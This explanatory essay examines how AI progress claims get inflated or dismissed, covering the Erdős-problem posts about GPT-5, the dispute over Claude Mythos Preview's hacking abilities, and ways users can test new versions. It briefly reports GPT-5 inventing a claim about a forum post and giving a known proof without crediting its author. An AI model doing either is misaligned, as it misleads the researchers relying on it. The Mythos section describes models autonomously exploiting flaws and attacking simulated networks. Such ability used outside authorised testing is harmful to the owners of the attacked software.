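A company has strong commercial reasons to make a new model's gains look large. A good result can attract new customers and persuade existing ones to upgrade to a more expensive plan. Journalists, investors and customers are most attentive on launch day, and a single number, such as a rank, is easy to repeat. Singh and colleagues describe Arena's influence on the media and the AI industry as enormous, so a high rank there is worth a lot of effort.

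The people who build a model have their own reasons to select favourable results. The anonymous post about Llama 4 described pressure to produce acceptable results by a deadline. Whether or not that account is true, a team that has spent months on a model has an interest in showing its managers that the work succeeded. But the team can lose its managers' trust if the selection is exposed. LeCun told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg was upset and "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

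A company can also benefit when its old model looks weak. If customers think the old model is nearly as good as the new one, they have less reason to switch, and the company has to keep running both on scarce hardware. The old model may score poorly without anyone intending it, because engineers spend weeks finding prompts and building a harness that suit the new model and have little reason to do the same for the old one. Once the company retires the old model, customers can no longer repeat the comparison. None of the examples here shows a company deliberately handicapping its own older model, and a company that still sells the old one to price-conscious customers has some reason to treat it fairly.

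Selection is also partly unavoidable. Someone choosing among a dozen models needs a summary, and any summary leaves out most of the results. It can be reasonable to test a new model in its best harness, since that shows what it can do. It was also defensible for Meta to prefer comparing Behemoth with other models that did not reason at length, because reasoning models are slower and cost more to run.

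Companies also publish results that do not help sales, usually in the longer system cards. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5 did no better than o3 on its staff's own research problems. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, for which it soon apologised.

That defence works better when customers can find the omitted result elsewhere. If a benchmark is missing from a launch table, a customer can look for it in the system card or wait for an independent test, though few will read a system card, and most people see and share the launch table instead. But a customer on April 5 could not have found out how the downloadable Maverick would rank on Arena, because its score did not appear there until after users had complained.

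## The GPT-5 Erdős posts of October 2025 and the rewards for striking claims

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten that nobody had solved before. The solutions were real, but mathematicians had already published all of them, some decades earlier. Meta had promoted Llama 4 by choosing a flattering score, whereas OpenAI's staff made their claim stronger as they reworded it, though the result hadn't changed.

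### How ten references became ten proofs

The problems came from a website that Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started in 2023 as a list for his own use. It had nearly 1,000 entries by August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Bloom marked a problem "open" if he did not know of a solution. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), the label meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked online without finding a published solution. Such a search could easily miss a solution. For example, the solution to problem 490 was in a paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős", a title that could describe many papers.

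One evening that October, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought that problem 339 looked too easy to still be unsolved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he had previously used Google to check such suspicions, but this time he asked ChatGPT. GPT-5 Pro found a published solution on the first attempt, given only a screenshot of the problem's page.

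Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted about this around October 11. He called the model "superhuman at literature search" and wrote that it had "solved" problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago" (quoted in eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype*, 2025). Anyone who read the whole post would have understood that GPT-5 had not proved anything new.

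Sawhney then joined Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, to run the same search on every problem the site listed as open. Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and "significant partial progress" on eleven others. The post was also true, but to understand it, readers now had to know whose list it was and what "open" meant on it.

On Friday, October 17, Bubeck posted again, this time without the explanation. About 100,000 people saw the post, according to Marcus's *Erdosgate*. The Decoder criticised him for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" when he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, made an unambiguous claim that was wrong. He wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He also claimed progress on another eleven, and said that all of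 these problems had been open for decades.

The words "previously unsolved" made a literature search sound like a set of new proofs. A website can list a problem as open after someone has solved it, but "previously unsolved" means that nobody had. "Found" was ambiguous, since people find both existing papers and new proofs, but "open for decades" ruled out the reading that GPT-5 had only found existing papers. Problem 1043, one of the ten, came from a 1958 paper, and Christian Pommerenke had published the solution in 1961.

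Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found references he was unaware of. (The Decoder quoted the word as "misinterpretation", which would have put some of the blame on readers.) Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that OpenAI's staff had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil deleted his post.

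Bubeck deleted his Friday post the next day and said that people had misunderstood him. Marcus did not believe him. Bubeck had described the search accurately less than a week earlier, so he knew the solutions were old. But someone planning to pass them off as new would probably not have started by saying they were old. Weil may have misread "listed as open", as many people outside mathematics would have. In a later post, Bubeck conceded that he had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion".

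### What GPT-5 had done

Bubeck and colleagues published a full account in November. GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten more, and found a misprint in the statement of another. The team used the same prompt for every problem, giving GPT-5 a link or screenshot and telling it to search the internet for a solution even though the site listed the problem as open.

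Mathematicians usually search the literature by following citations or guessing which phrase an earlier author used. Both methods fail when the answer is in a paper about something else. A 1984 paper had settled problem 515, which concerns integrals along a path to infinity, by proving a more general theorem in different vocabulary, without mentioning Erdős or the problem. The solution to problem 1043 appeared in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and the main work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. A published review of the 1961 paper did not mention the comment. GPT-5 found it, then translated and explained the German so that Sawhney and Sellke could check the argument.

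For problem 750, GPT-5 did more than a search engine would have. It found a 1982 result about a slightly different question and, without being asked, pointed out an easy step from that result to a partial answer to Erdős's question.

Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 invented a reference, although it sometimes overstated partial progress. Sellke works for OpenAI, so this praise needs outside support. *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes Bloom, who said in his complaint that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough". He and Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, soon began to post failed AI searches on the site as well. If a model that is good at finding old solutions can't find one, the problem is more likely to be unsolved.

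Only one of the Erdős results was new. GPT-5 contributed an idea on problem 848 that, combined with earlier suggestions by three people on the site's forum, allowed Sawhney and Sellke to settle it. An accurate claim in November would therefore have been one new solution, with credit shared between GPT-5 and several people, and ten old ones.

The same paper describes two experts who, in good faith, mistook a known proof for a new one. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, and an invented claim that one of them had already asked the question on a web forum, it produced an elegant and correct proof. They were delighted, but later learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the identical proof almost three years before. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, though it cited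 his paper when someone asked it again in a new conversation. Weil's careless wording had made a reference sound like a proof, whereas Guruswami and Gopalan were misled because GPT-5 gave them a known proof without the reference.

### The mockery was inaccurate too

Marcus wrote that GPT-5 had "crawled the web for solutions to already-solved problems", though he admitted that he was oversimplifying slightly. A friend of his compared the episode to telling your girlfriend that you had figured something out when you had just googled it. But people had googled these problems without finding the solutions.

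Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, went further, writing that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". This reverses what happened, because GPT-5 gave Sawhney and Sellke the references they asked for, and Weil left them out. Olson also took the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier", but a badly worded post about a literature search is hardly evidence for or against that.

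Within a week, readers could find GPT-5 described as having solved ten famous problems or as having merely copied from the web. The accurate description, that it was a research tool that had found papers experts had missed, attracted less attention. Nusca, eWeek, The Decoder and Marcus all quoted Hassabis's one-word verdict, but only Nusca quoted Bloom's praise.

### Evidence on what attracts clicks and shares

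The best experiment on wording comes from Upworthy, a website that used to show visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed 22,743 of these tests, with about 105,000 versions of stories, 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. Because all the headlines in a test were for the same story, the wording must have caused the difference.

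The effect is small for a single headline. By these figures, about 1,540 of every 100,000 people who saw a headline clicked on it, so a negative word would add about 35 clicks. That is too few for a writer to notice, but a publisher who tests headlines every day would gradually learn to write more negative ones.

Ranking can add to the effect of wording. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 800 Twitter users in February 2023 to judge posts from their own feeds. Twitter's algorithm had chosen some of the posts, and the others were the newest from accounts the users followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest posts. For hostility to the other political side, the figures were 46% and 38%. The users did not prefer the political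 posts that the algorithm had chosen.

Neither study concerned AI. Upworthy's stories were mostly uplifting or indignant human-interest pieces from the mid-2010s, and the strongest results on Twitter were about politics. The 2.3% therefore isn't a reliable estimate for posts about GPT-5, although anger at a company for removing a favourite model may have the same effect as political anger.

The studies also fit the mockery better than the boast, because Weil's post was cheerful and cheerful words reduced clicks in Upworthy's tests. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) may help explain why the post spread. It followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 and found that people were 70% more likely to share the false ones. The false stories were also more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise. The study was observational, so novelty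 may not have been the cause. But it is more surprising to hear that AI solved ten problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades than that it found ten old papers.

True claims can also attract a lot of attention. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a genuine solution to an Erdős problem. The post had 6.93 million views, about 70 times as many as Bubeck's, when *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced it. OpenAI's account has a far larger audience than Bubeck's, so the comparison provides little evidence about how a claim's truth affects its reach. Altman's Death Star picture, which made no checkable claim, had received almost as many views as OpenAI's post.

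### Why "slightly better at some tasks" seldom pays

People who comment on AI for a living make money from attention, which brings them subscribers, advertising, speaking invitations and consulting work. In late 2024, X (formerly Twitter) also began basing its payments to popular accounts on how much paying subscribers engaged with their posts.

Readers who believe "This changes everything" can act on it by trying the model, learning a skill or buying a course. Readers who believe "It is all hype" don't need to do any of that, and they may feel flattered if they already suspected it. Both claims are short, and people can repeat them without having used the model. Someone who reports that a new version is slightly better at some tasks has to name the tasks, and most readers don't do them. The report therefore has a small audience, though it may be more useful to those readers than either slogan.

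Extreme impressions would dominate even if nobody exaggerated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new version is 2 points better than the last on a 100-point scale. A thousand people try it and post their honest impressions, which vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 55 of them will think it at least 10 points better, and another 55 will think it at least 6 points worse. If striking posts reach 20 times as many readers as ordinary ones, these 110 people will receive about 71% of all views. Readers will mostly see people who found a large improvement disagreeing with people who found a decline, although the average impression, that of a small improvement, is correct.

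Commentators also face few consequences for being wrong. Weil's claim was refuted within hours because it was precise and the person who kept the list of Erdős problems used the website where Weil posted it. Nobody keeps a list that could settle whether a model "feels smarter". In spring 2026, claims that Claude had become 67% dumber spread widely even though they were easier to check than most.

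Companies pay some of these commentators directly. CNBC reported in February 2026 that Microsoft and Google had paid creators between $400,000 and $600,000 to promote their AI products. A contract that large gives a creator an obvious reason to find the next version exciting. Their videos may still be accurate, and a company may well choose creators who already liked its products.

Early access is a less visible reward. A reviewer who gets a model a week before release can publish on launch day, when interest is highest. Companies decide who gets it, so a reviewer may worry that they will lose the next invitation if they write a harsh review, even if nobody has ever threatened this. The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guidelines list early access to a product among the benefits that may need disclosure. But the audience learns from a disclosure only that a relationship exists, not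 what the reviewer would have said without one or which other reviewers the company left out.

Early access also benefits readers. Ethan Mollick, who had tried GPT-5 before its release, gave one of the more useful early reactions when he warned about its router. Sceptics have incentives too, since a newsletter whose readers subscribed for criticism of AI may lose some of them if it praises AI.

### From old papers to new proofs

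For a few months after the posts, it was right to doubt any claim that AI had solved an Erdős problem. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used AI to solve problem 333, which they believed no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Barreto wrote that he had now "fallen for this twice". In January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems listed as open on the site. Its models had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine, so even in a careful study, most of the successes were solutions that already existed.

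But by January 4, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Tao said it demonstrated a "genuine increase in capability", but noted that people had later found most previous AI solutions in the literature.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A carefully scaled grid gives slightly more, but for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Erdős thought no arrangement could exceed this limit. The model used number theory to construct arrangements that exceed it for infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin of Princeton then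 showed that they can have at least n^1.014 pairs.

Exactly six months earlier, in November, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had written in the paper by Bubeck and colleagues that AI was not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. Now he wrote that if a human had submitted this proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, he would have recommended accepting it "without any hesitation". His earlier assessment fitted the models he had used, but OpenAI then built a better one. Scientific American's statement in early 2026 that AI was "nowhere near" solving major open problems also became outdated within a few months.

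The pace then increased. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to a model. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quoted one mathematician who said a human who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Saying that the model solved 372 problems would still overstate the result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of them, or about 234, as fully solved, and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI withdrew 3 proofs and repaired 14 in the first four days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

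On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Less than two weeks later, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that dozens of open problems had been solved within a few months, some by AI alone and others by people relying heavily on AI.

Weil's false claim was therefore poor evidence about what later versions would be able to prove, though it gave people a good reason to wait for independent checks before believing OpenAI's next announcement. Even the correct account, that GPT-5 had found references but no proofs, described only one model's results on one set of problems in one month.

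### Whether the false claim made people doubt the true ones

If OpenAI had lost trust over the October posts, its unit distance result would have been the most likely to suffer, since it also concerned an Erdős problem. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, wrote that OpenAI "claims" to have a proof, and then immediately reminded readers of Weil's post. This caution did not last long, because outside mathematicians had checked the proof before the announcement. Bloom co-wrote a companion paper about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* concluded that OpenAI seemed to have been more careful this time. Marcus, who had named the earlier affair "Erdosgate", called the new result "clearly impressive" the day after the announcement.

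Weariness with hype probably misled more people than this episode did. A Quanta Magazine journalist with 25 years in the job recalled expecting AI to have a limited effect on mathematics, partly because "tech industry hype was not new to me." Reporting on the subject in late 2025 and early 2026 changed the journalist's mind. Someone who had only followed the arguments online would have had less reason to reconsider.

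The most interesting sceptical response, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, accepted the proof but questioned what it showed about the new model. It pointed out that the mathematician Xiao Ma had got the same disproof from the older GPT-5.5 Pro, which the public could already use. The essay argued that the discovery might therefore reflect a longer search or better prompts, and that companies should test their previous models on the same problem before presenting a result as a new ability.

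This is a fair demand, but the two models did not face the same task. Ma told GPT-5.5 Pro that someone had already disproved the conjecture, which most mathematicians had believed was true. Knowing which answer is right saves a lot of effort. Similarly, Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it the answer was unknown. GPT-5.5 Pro may therefore have had much of the necessary skill but been unable to make the discovery unprompted. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model made such discoveries easier, which fits Ma's experiment and is a more modest claim than saying the model had a new kind of ability.

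The essay also asked why, if models were so close to doing research, "tons more math problems" weren't already being solved. That was a reasonable question in May, less than five months before OpenAI's October release.

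## Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over whether its abilities were exaggerated

Bloom could refute Weil's claim about the Erdős problems within hours because the problems and the old papers were public. Six months later, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that only selected organisations would get it. This claim was more alarming, and hardly anyone outside the company could test it. Some security experts called it marketing. Later measurements support the most important part of the claim, but also show that rivals were closer behind than the announcement led many people to think.

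### What Anthropic claimed and published

The dispute is about how well Mythos Preview can find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use, and exploit them by building attacks that work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed a "leap" in both skills. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to secure their software before similar models spread. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. Willison wrote the same day that restricting access to the model sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

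The strongest published evidence came from an Anthropic test of whether models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser, all since fixed, into working exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

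The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was less well supported. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic extrapolated from these to the rest, but it had sent contractors the flaws it considered most severe, so the 198 may not have been typical.

Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing them would have helped attackers. For some, Anthropic instead published a hash of its report. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code to check that the text hasn't changed. The hashes can prove that Anthropic had the reports in April, but until the company releases the reports, readers can't tell whether the flaws are serious or even real. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

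### The sceptics

In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an expert who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know what part people had played in finding the flaws. Marcus was more worried than the expert, noting that an AI can cause harm without general intelligence. Anthropic's partners could try the model, but they were not neutral because the company had given them free credits.

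Other critics objected that a warning about a product's dangers also advertises its power. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" after a scan of curl with the model found a single low-severity flaw. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "marketing hype". Both remarks appear in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay in which a security tester goes through the sceptics' arguments one by one.

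The most widespread objection was that other models could do the same work. Stanislav Fort is the founder of AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested eight small, cheap models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

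Fort wrote that Mythos was almost certainly very capable and that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive its abilities were. Others left out the first point. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, went well beyond his results, and Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, called a smaller model "just as good" although it needed more help from its user.

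### Whether the small models did the same job

Mythos had searched whole projects, while Fort gave the small models the function that contained the flaw, explained some of its context and, for OpenBSD, added a hint about what to consider. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to looking for a needle in two pieces of straw instead of a haystack.

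A model searching a whole project also has to recognise safe code. After a reader raised this point, Fort gave six of the models the flawed FreeBSD function and the corrected one, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the corrected version in 12 of 18. In a project with 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a scanner with that rate of false alarms would flag about 6,700 functions. Ordinary functions should cause fewer false alarms because they resemble flawed code less closely than corrected code does, but even a 1% rate would produce about 100.

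Fort replied that the software around the model can narrow the search and filter out the mistakes. This is a fair point, because Anthropic's researchers narrowed the search too. They had Claude rank each project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then told each copy of Mythos to focus on one file. In *System Over Model*, AISLE tested a scanner built on cheaper models. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the scanner rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE did not claim that it rediscovered the OpenBSD one.

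The essay also describes a more equal test by Semgrep, a company that makes code scanners. Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models the right file and a set of tools, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. Most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. This is odd given Fort's perfect score on FreeBSD, and suggests that the wording of his prompts helped.

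Semgrep's result doesn't prove that the older models could never have found these flaws. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw during a thousand runs on that project. A model that spots a flaw in 2% of its attempts has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of missing it ten times in a row, but will almost certainly find it in 500 attempts. Cheap models could do part of the job once somebody told them where to look, but nobody has shown that they could have replaced Mythos.

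Fort did not ask the models to build working exploits, which is where Anthropic had reported the largest gain.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos Preview and had no product to sell. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed 73% of expert-level tasks, each of which tests a particular hacking skill. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

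The institute also used a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, no one was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks and that its ability against well-defended ones was unknown.

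Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well. It passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview in the same comparison, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also finished The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI saw a broad trend of hacking ability emerging as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. Customers could already buy GPT-5.5, so Schneier and others concluded that Mythos was nothing special.

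However, the institute had first tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The partners got a later version, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that version's results in May, including the first successes on a second simulation, Cooling Tower.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
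| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

The sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with a model that shared the name Mythos Preview but was weaker than the one Anthropic was restricting. Even so, ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least as much as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Better evidence came from new tests that were hard enough to separate the best models. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results from two of them. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Mythos Preview built the most serious kind of exploit for 21 of them. No other model did so in the standard harness, and the only other success, on two flaws, used a proprietary harness. Of the 898 known flaws in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview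 succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

University researchers led the design of both tests, but Anthropic itself ran the trials of Mythos Preview. The ExploitBench team then checked the results and transcripts. This evidence is weaker than a fully independent test but much stronger than an unsupported claim by the company.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, the later version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploiting flaws was real.

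Epoch AI was less sure that the model had improved at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations had also begun searching much harder, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone. If a model finds one flaw for every $1,000 of computing, a company that triples its spending may find three times as many flaws without any improvement in the model.

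Results from individual projects are mixed. Firefox fixed 423 security flaws in April, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* attributes 271 of them to Mythos. But Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 had earlier found 112 in the same browser, all of them real. Mythos found only one flaw in curl, perhaps because other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. But Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported at the end of June that AISLE had discovered 6 of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl. If those were in the code when Mythos scanned it, Mythos missed them.

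XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, found it substantially better than GPT-5.5 at spotting flaws when both could only read the code. But XBOW thought GPT-5.5, which cost much less to run, was probably the better choice for most purposes. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. These could save a lot of labour, since people have to check what the model reports.

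### What "seven months ahead of trend" means

Epoch AI drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025. A model is seven months ahead of trend if the line reaches its score seven months after the model appeared. How far ahead a model is therefore depends on the slope of the line as well as on the model's score.

AISI's estimates show how much the slope can matter. Like METR, the institute estimates time horizons, but for hacking tasks and at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons doubled every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Suppose the trend stood at one hour in November and a model released five months later had a time horizon of four hours. Those two doublings would take 16 months at the earlier rate and 9.4 months at the revised one.

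8-month doubling: 2 × 8 − 5 = 11 months ahead

4.7-month doubling: 2 × 4.7 − 5 = 4.4 months ahead

The same model on the same tasks looks like either a shock or a good but unsurprising release, depending on which trend line it is compared with. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat AISI's faster trend, but the institute could not tell by how much because the models succeeded on nearly all of its longest tasks. Epoch AI's margin of error ranged from 3 to 13 months.

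A trend line based on dates also doesn't show why a model is better. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi argued that Mythos was not a break in the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed. He still thought it had crossed a threshold at which its hacking skills became "quite scary". Both can be true, since steady improvement can still take a model past a threshold.

### How the claim looks in December 2026

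AISI has since built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) put the cost of the fastest run at about $50. It also noted that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error had given the model a head start.

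The institute has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so Mythos has no score there. CyScenarioBench, security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, allows a rough comparison. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2%. In September, five months after the announcement, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, so one rival model scored about twice as high as Mythos Preview.

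This fits Anthropic's April warning that such abilities would soon spread. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were also catching up. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The same month, a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a new open-weight model, was still well below the frontier (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

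Anthropic was therefore right about exploitation, and the critics who dismissed the whole announcement as marketing were wrong. But the sceptics were right that older models could already find many flaws and that Anthropic's lead would be short. It is much harder to say whether the restriction prevented any attacks. The release of GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe, but that model was clearly worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits. In June, Anthropic itself released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model.

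### What a motive can show

Anthropic stood to gain from the warning, which made the company look both advanced and responsible. Participants would also pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping the model from everyone else, which is some evidence that it was sincere, but it was short of computing power that spring and might have struggled to serve more customers anyway.

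A motive makes a statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has built a model this dangerous. If the company would issue a warning 90% of the time when it had such a model and 45% of the time when it did not, hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate to

0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.45) = 46%

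If the company would warn just as often either way, the warning is not evidence and the estimate should stay at 30%. Pointing out the motive can cancel the increase, but it doesn't justify going below 30%. Only evidence about the model could justify a lower estimate, and there was very little in April. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host accused of having been too alarmist about Mythos, was reasonable to call himself "50/50" on whether its abilities had been overstated (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

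OpenAI similarly warned in August that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", a higher level of hacking ability than it had assigned to any earlier model. The warning was also good advertising, and GPT-6 Astra later solved Zero Energy.

The sceptics also had interests in the dispute. AISLE sells a competing way to find flaws, and Schneier advises the company. But Fort published his prompts and the models' full answers, and several of the models are free to download, so readers who distrusted his motives could repeat the test. In April, most readers could not test Anthropic's claims this way and had to wait for someone with access to Mythos Preview to do it.

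## How to test whether a new version differs

Anyone with an account can test most new versions, though few people could test Claude Mythos Preview. A user can find out in an afternoon which of two versions suits their own work. Showing that one version is a point or two better than another takes thousands of questions.

### Stating the claim and fixing the settings

The claim that "Claude got dumber" is testable only after someone specifies the task, the two versions and the settings. A testable version would be that Claude Opus 5.5, run in Claude Code at high effort, fixes fewer bugs in Python programs than Claude Opus 5 under the same conditions.

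The claim also determines what the tester should hold constant. To compare two models, the tester needs snapshots of both and should run them with the same harness, reasoning effort and prompts. A comparison of two products should leave the default settings alone, because they are part of what customers get. In March 2026, a test of Claude Code with effort fixed at high would have missed the lower default that was causing some of the complaints.

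The old version is often no longer available, especially in an app, so users can compare versions only if they prepared in advance. They can save a set of prompts with the answers, the date and the settings, then run the same prompts again when something seems wrong.

The tester should choose the tasks before seeing any results. The tasks should resemble the work that the claim is about, and a model should not be able to score well on them through a fixed habit, as GPT-4 did in 2023 by calling every number prime. It also helps to write down in advance how many tasks to run, how to score them and how large a difference would matter. Someone who decides these things afterwards can easily keep only the results that fit their suspicion, much as a company can publish only the best of many scores.

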